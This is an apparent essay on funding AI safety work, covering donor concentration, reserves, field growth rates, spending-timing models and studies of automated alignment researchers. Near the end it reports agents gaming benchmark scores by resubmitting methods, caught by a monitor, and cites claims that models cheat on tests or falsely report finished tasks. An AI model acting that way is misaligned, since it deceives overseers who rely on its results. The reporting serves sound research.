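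One person who replied to Chen suggested that such a crash might not matter much, because if AI company shares fell after progress stalled, researchers would have more time and funding would matter less. The argument fails if the shares fell for another reason, such as Chen's example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. Donors would then lose their money while the technology kept advancing.

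The link between wealth and risk is also the best argument for donors to keep some AI shares. If AI advances faster than investors expect, the shares will probably rise just as safety research becomes more urgent. This supports owning shares in many AI companies rather than keeping most of a fortune in one.

The field's limited capacity to absorb funding gives donors a reason to sell volatile assets. If the field could use $4 billion well in a given year but would waste much of anything beyond that, it would lose more from a halving of donors' wealth than it would gain from a doubling. Donors with a fixed budget in mind should therefore accept a lower average return in exchange for a steadier one.

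Many Anthropic shareholders have preferred to wait before selling. *Most donors get risk wrong* reports that when the company's staff could sell some shares in April 2026, buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. Those who kept their shares did very well, since the company's value rose sharply before it listed in November. The article still advises large donors to take more risk in choosing grants and less with the wealth that pays for them. The founders can't yet follow the second part of this advice because their lock-up prevents most sales until 2027. A group that hires now in expectation of their gifts is therefore also betting on Anthropic's share price.

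In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours expects that much of the new funding could take years to distribute because there are too few grantmakers. Donors who sell early could keep the proceeds in bonds and a broad mix of shares until grantmakers find good uses for them. Meanwhile, the money would also serve as a reserve for the field.

### Reserves, endowments and diversification

A group can estimate how long it would survive losing a donor by dividing its reserve, measured in months of total spending, by the share of income that donor provides. A group with six months in reserve could continue unchanged for two years after losing a donor that provided 25% of its income, the share the Arms Control Association got from MacArthur. If the donor provided 75%, the group would have eight months.

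Having more donors protects a group only if they are unlikely to leave together. If a group has three equally important donors, each with an independent 10% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is 0.1%. If all three hold mostly Anthropic shares and would stop giving after the same crash, that chance could be close to 10%. To estimate this risk, a group has to ask donors what they own, which many small nonprofits would find awkward.

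Freeman and Van Reenen propose a small payment on every grant. At 2%, these payments would take more than 37 years to add up to the $1.2 billion that Coefficient Giving seems to provide in one year. Protection against losing the largest donor therefore has to come from that donor or from others of similar wealth.

An endowment lets an organisation live on investment income. If it can safely spend 4% of the fund each year, a group that costs $5 million a year to run needs $125 million. An endowed group has great freedom to criticise companies and donors, but it can also continue long after its work has stopped being useful. A donor who thinks the most dangerous period will come within ten years has little reason to pay for salaries in 2060.

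Funding senior posts for ten years would be cheaper. If each post costs $250,000 a year and the money earns 4% above inflation, the donor needs to set aside about $2 million per post. A hundred posts would cost about $200 million, or an eighth of the field's estimated philanthropic income for 2026. These posts would go to the experienced people who are hardest to replace, and who could keep training newcomers through a bad year. Most of the money would have to be in safe investments outside the AI industry, or a crash that cut the field's other funding could end these posts too.

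Funders can also plan their own departure. MacArthur's staff told the evaluators that a foundation should have a concrete exit plan from the start, avoid ambiguous messages and keep coordinating with the funders who remain. A large funder could promise to pay two-thirds of its usual amount in the first year after leaving and one-third in the second. This would cost Coefficient Giving about $1.2 billion in total. The promise would be much more credible if Coefficient Giving held that sum in a separate fund with few shares in Meta or the AI companies.

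## Choosing a growth rate when time may be short

A field that grows slowly loses less when a donor leaves, but it may have produced few results by the time somebody needs them. New recruits take up other people's time at first and make up for it later, so the best growth rate depends on how many years they have to do so.

### The same field at 25% and 60% a year

Suppose a field starts with 100 researchers, each of whom does one unit of work a year, and grows at a yearly rate g. Its total work over T years is

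100 × ((1 + g)^T − 1)/g

A field that produces 100 units of work in its first year and grows 25% a year produces 100 + 125 + 156 = 381 units over three years. At 60% growth, it produces 100 + 160 + 256 = 516. Since 381 is 74% of 516, the faster-growing field produces more useful work only if its average quality stays above 74% of the slower-growing field's.

| Years until the research is due | Total work at 25% growth | Total work at 60% growth | Relative quality at which the two are equal |
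|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 260 | 87% |
| 3 | 381 | 516 | 74% |
| 5 | 821 | 1,581 | 52% |
| 8 | 1,984 | 6,992 | 28% |

A short deadline makes fast growth harder to justify, because there is little reason to hire people who will become useful only after the deadline. It is still a good reason to spend quickly on people who can already do the work.

The 74% threshold is less demanding than it looks. If 381 units of the faster field's work were as good as the slower field's and the other 135 were worthless, its average quality would be 74%. Faster growth is therefore worse only if the additional recruits lower the quality of everyone else's work.

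Nobody knows the deadline, so a funder has to weigh the possibilities. Suppose fast growth cut average quality to 60%. The faster field would have done 19% less useful work after three years, but more than twice as much after eight. If the deadline is one of these two and each doubling of useful work is worth the same, the funder should choose fast growth unless it thinks the chance of the three-year deadline is above about 78%. This calculation ignores cost, and the faster field uses 3.5 times as many researcher-years over eight years.

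### How recruits affect everyone else's work

In the earlier laboratory example, each newcomer added a net 0.3 of an experienced researcher's work in the first year. Under the same assumption, the faster field's three-year lead shrinks from 35% to 19%, and the quality threshold rises from 74% to 84%. Over eight years, the threshold rises only from 28% to 33%. If each newcomer instead did a tenth of an experienced researcher's work and took up half of a colleague's time, the faster field would fall slightly behind over three years.

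Weak recruits can do more damage when they start training others. Suppose recruits to the slower field become as good as the people who train them, but recruits to the faster field become only r times as good as the average person already there. The faster field's useful output then grows by g × r a year. If r is 0.8, output grows by 48% a year, and average quality falls to 58% of its original level by the eighth year, but the faster field still produces much more useful output than the slower one. If r is 0.4, output grows by only 24% a year and never catches up with the slower field's, even though the faster field has more than five times as many people by the eighth year. Output grows at the same rate in both fields when r is about 0.42.

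Growth of 60% a year would also turn 1,100 people into almost 30,000 by the eighth year. The mentor limit makes that implausible unless most recruits arrive already trained.

A wrong result can be worse than none, but the calculations so far count the worst research as worth zero. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating every unchallenged safety claim as a possible single point of failure, because a false sense of security could be catastrophic. Suppose a misleading result persuades a government to rely on a faulty test and cancels out 50 researcher-years of good work. Three more such results in the faster field than in the slower one would erase its three-year lead of 135 units. Mediocre work does less damage, by making reviewers and officials search longer for good work.

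The paper's remedy is to have independent teams try to break each other's results, and to reward this at least as much as original discoveries. But those teams need experienced people too, so a fast-growing field would have to take some of them away from new research.

### Ord on early and late work

Growth is only one use of early effort. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) compares an hour's work now with an hour's work later for people trying to prevent catastrophes that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

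His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. A researcher who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may discover that it was wrong, that another risk mattered more, or that somebody else would have done the work anyway. Later researchers know more about the threat and may have better tools.

Ord also gives reasons to start early:

- Changing course helps more if it happens before people have gone far in the wrong direction.
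- Training people and making organisations more efficient pays off for longer.
- An early hour spent persuading others to join could plausibly produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Some research has stages that must follow one another, so adding people at the end can't replace an early start. Ord is least sure about how much this matters.

He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or on changing course could have ten times as much. These are order-of-magnitude guesses. He also warned that rapid growth could lower a movement's standards, change its values or make it more likely to collapse.

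Ord's advice assumed that roughly human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. The surveys he cited gave a 50% chance of it by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. Twelve of those years have passed, and some forecasts are now much earlier. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a forecasting model whose median date for superhuman AI is mid-2030. By Ord's own reasoning, direct research should now take a larger share of the effort, because people can see the problem more clearly and recruits have less time to do enough work to justify their training.

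In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the evidence can't settle the date and that people should therefore plan a portfolio of work for a range of dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes a similar case. Delaying some long-term work, such as building up AI safety research in China, has drawbacks. Work aimed at an early deadline also creates a research community that can move to other problems if the deadline comes later.

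### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate how much of its capital a funder should spend each year. The deadline in their calculation is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

The model has a single funder that controls all the money for AI safety. Each year it buys research, buys influence over how companies develop AI, and invests the rest. With the standard settings, its money M and its stock of research R change at these yearly rates:

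Change in M = rM − x − y

Change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03R

Here r is the return on investments, x is spending on research and y is spending on influence. A similar equation describes influence, which fades faster and gets more expensive as competitors arrive. Research and influence together determine the chance that AGI goes well, which follows an S-shaped curve. Early progress helps little, further progress helps a lot, and then the benefit levels off. A program searches for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI.

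The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more new research. By the earlier formula for compressing time, building the same stock of research in half the time would cost about five times as much. Cook and Corlouer start the funder with $4 billion and assume that investments return 20% a year at first, falling towards 8.5%. Cook estimated the inputs himself and says he spent as little as five minutes on some of them.

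The table gives the average share of capital the funder would spend each year from 2022 to 2030 under the model's schedule. The figures in brackets show how much the schedule improves the result compared with spending 4% every year.

| Median date for AGI | Making AGI safe is easy | Medium difficulty | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (38% better) | 30% (39% better) | 35% (12% better) |
| 2040 | 18% (18% better) | 12% (15% better) | 8% (6% better) |
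| 2050 | 15% (12% better) | 10% (12% better) | 5% to 6.5% (2% better) |

Funders were spending at most about 3% a year at the time, so every cell suggests spending faster. The case for doing so is strong if AGI is near, but if AGI is far away and the problem is hard, the best schedule is only slightly better than spending 4% a year.

The best rate falls if investments grow more slowly or if the funder has less money. A funder with less money does better by saving until it can reach the steep part of the curve. Halving the starting money lowers the modelled result by 31%. This soon mattered because the $4 billion estimate of starting money was based on about $32 billion in donors' wealth, including Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion, and his company FTX filed for bankruptcy 18 days after Cook and Corlouer published.

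An update to *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* at the end of November 2022 added a simulation that treats nearly all the inputs as uncertain and allows investments to lose money. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6% a year, and the best simple two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The simulation used few samples, but it is probably a better guide than the table because it doesn't require knowing the difficulty or the date. In a rival model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeds 5%, even if AGI is near. A commenter on the first paper thought its 2% yearly allowance for other catastrophes was far too high. Lowering that figure would slow the recommended spending further.

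Anthropic's founders might give $24 billion to AI safety. Spending 5% of that a year would be $1.2 billion, and 35% would be $8.4 billion. The model doesn't help much in deciding whether the field could use the larger sum, because it assumes that the returns to spending follow the same curve every year. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that funders were short of people to vet projects and of good projects that could grow, and that early grants might ease both shortages. They expect the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research funded by others.

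### Spending now, building capacity or waiting

Donors who want to spend much more right away point out that a donation adds proportionally more to a charity's budget while others are giving less. If others will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, another $100,000 adds 10% to this year's budget but only 1% to next year's. Early money can also pay for managers who will later help spend the larger sum. One supporter of faster spending estimates that funding every AI safety nonprofit until superhuman AI arrives would cost about $7 billion in today's money, while donors may have more than $100 billion for the cause.

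These figures show that the money may exist, but they don't show that there are enough good people to hire with it. If good groups can't hire faster without getting worse, the extra money will raise pay or go to weaker groups. The larger sums may also arrive late or not at all.

Funders who favour building capacity would start with grantmakers, managers and founders. The Counterfactual, a blog, proposes adding a grantmaking track to an existing fellowship and using headhunters to place graduates in lasting jobs. It also proposes offering senior researchers at AI companies $500,000 to $1 million a year to switch to safety work. Hiring 100 of them at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about 6% of the field's estimated philanthropic income.

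Training people from scratch may take too long. Someone who enters the field in 2027 and needs three years before they can mentor won't train anyone until 2030. Senior recruits avoid most of that delay, but they are scarce. A founder also can't hire a team before receiving funding, so capacity and spending have to grow partly at the same time.

Other donors would invest most of the money and spend it shortly before or after AI systems begin to do most AI research. By then they would know more about the problem and could have far more money. The $7 billion estimate above depends on the same optimism about investments. It assumes that donors' investments double each year while the field's budget grows 1.6-fold, so each year of funding costs 20% less in today's money than the year before. On that assumption, five years of funding with a first-year budget of $1.6 billion would cost about $5.4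 billion. If investments returned 10% a year instead, it would cost about $19 billion.

Some AI-focused funds have recently more than doubled their money, but a donor can't count on that, particularly with tens of billions of dollars to invest. A crash could destroy much of the money, and donors may lose interest. Even if the investments do well, money spent late may buy little research. Cook and Corlouer assume that once everyone knows AGI is about to arrive, doubling research spending would produce less than 4% more research, because only a few people would have the skills and access to do anything useful.

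### Spending where researchers are not the limit

The Counterfactual argues that AI safety research can't absorb billions of dollars soon, but that media and politics can, because film studios, advertisers and campaign firms already have the staff to run large projects. The blog reports that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, a safety group, spent $310,000. In a spring 2026 Yale poll of voters on 30 issues, AI scored 24% and the cost of living 84%, so the blog argues there is plenty of room to turn mild public support into pressure on politicians.

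But an industry that can spend a billion dollars won't necessarily change anyone's mind with it. The blog's own example, a well-reviewed documentary about AI by an Oscar-winning director, sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States. The blog attributes this to poor distribution and recommends making programmes for streaming services instead. Streaming might reach more people, but Leicht's warning about a backlash against visible spending would still apply. Campaigns also have to decide which laws to ask for, and that often depends on research.

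Computing power contributes more directly to research. A laboratory can rent more processors soon after a grant arrives, and a shared cluster would let small groups run experiments they can't afford now. Some donors would set aside tens of billions of dollars to buy computing power for AI researchers later. But companies may be unwilling to sell it at the critical moment, and little work has gone into how to use it well. Equipment has similar limits in biosecurity. A donor can buy protective masks or machines that sequence the DNA of microbes in wastewater, but people still have to decide where to put them and interpret unusual results.

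How much research computing power can buy depends on how much of the work AI systems can do.

### What automated researchers have done so far

AI agents are now very good at improving a score that somebody else has defined. In the Anthropic fellowship study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small AI models. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small model for about 30 minutes and see its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and methods that made a model noticeably less capable didn't count.

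The leading method also improved results for all ten behaviours on another benchmark, which the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in longer simulated conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. These ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour each, five agents would cost about $130 for that time, excluding the processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

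The comparison favours the agents, as the study acknowledges. The agents could learn from each result, but the researchers had to submit an idea and stop. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. A better baseline would let researchers run several rounds of experiments too. Still, 30 further runs that started from human ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so an experienced person's initial suggestion added little on these tasks.

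The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. A monitoring system caught these attempts, and none became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is little evidence of what a more deceptive system could hide. The blog version's title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was bolder than the later wording, "well-characterized", which describes the evidence better.

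Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in Chen and colleagues' study, had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model and separate credits for experiments. One of the researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference submission.

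The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken software, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, much like the original authors' first ones, but abandoned them after small, unconvincing tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better study.

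Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. Another leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems with one of the questions. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. But the flaws were serious enough that bias is unlikely to explain both rejections.

The two studies are compatible because Chen and colleagues gave their agents a clear target and quick feedback, while the agents in the other study had to decide what would count as an answer. AI can already do some of the experimental work that safety teams wanted iterators to do, especially where a trustworthy benchmark exists.

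### The people who choose questions and check answers

Newer models may have some of the judgement that those agents lacked. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results, with a separate AI system writing the code for both the models and the human experts. On average across the tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed an estimated 2.3 times less computing time than the best human attempt to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is good evidence against assuming that experimental design will remain a human speciality, but the tasks gave quick, clear feedback and the researchers had already chosen the problems.

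Models did worse at judging which AI safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them to choose the better of two proposals and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. Random guessing would get 50%, and with so few pairs the model's true rate could be close to that. The test also measures agreement with the researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals are better, and not how the research turned out.

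In another field, AI agents have taken over much of the work without removing the need for experts. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes agents that work on ways for networked computers to agree on a shared record. The agents proposed designs, built them and constructed formal arguments about them, but people still had to set the goals and safety requirements, create the tests and review the results.

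Suppose that choosing the question and checking the answer take a fifth of the staff time on a project. If AI did all the other work, the same staff could complete at most five times as many projects. If choosing and checking then took twice as long per project, they could complete at most two and a half times as many.

Benchmarks can save a lot of checking when people trust them. Reading all 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study, at two hours each, would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. Reading only the ten best would take 20 hours, but someone would need a reliable score or another way to find them.

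Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this checking will be particularly difficult in research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents with the same training may also repeat the same mistake in a hundred apparently separate studies. The argument is mostly theoretical, though the paper cites current models that cheat on tests or falsely claim to have finished a task.

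People's role in the later stages of automation has been compared to that of a funding body, which sets the direction of research and evaluates the results. AI safety already has too few people who can do this well, so automation could increase demand for them while reducing demand for juniors. A laboratory could give its juniors some of the checking by paying them to repeat AI-generated experiments and look for mistakes. They would learn to judge research while doing work the field needs.

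Funders could measure whether automation is easing the shortage by repeating Kirgis and colleagues' test with each new generation of models and recording how many hours the experts spend on it. Even an excellent paper written by a model saves reviewers no time if checking it takes them as long as doing the research would have.
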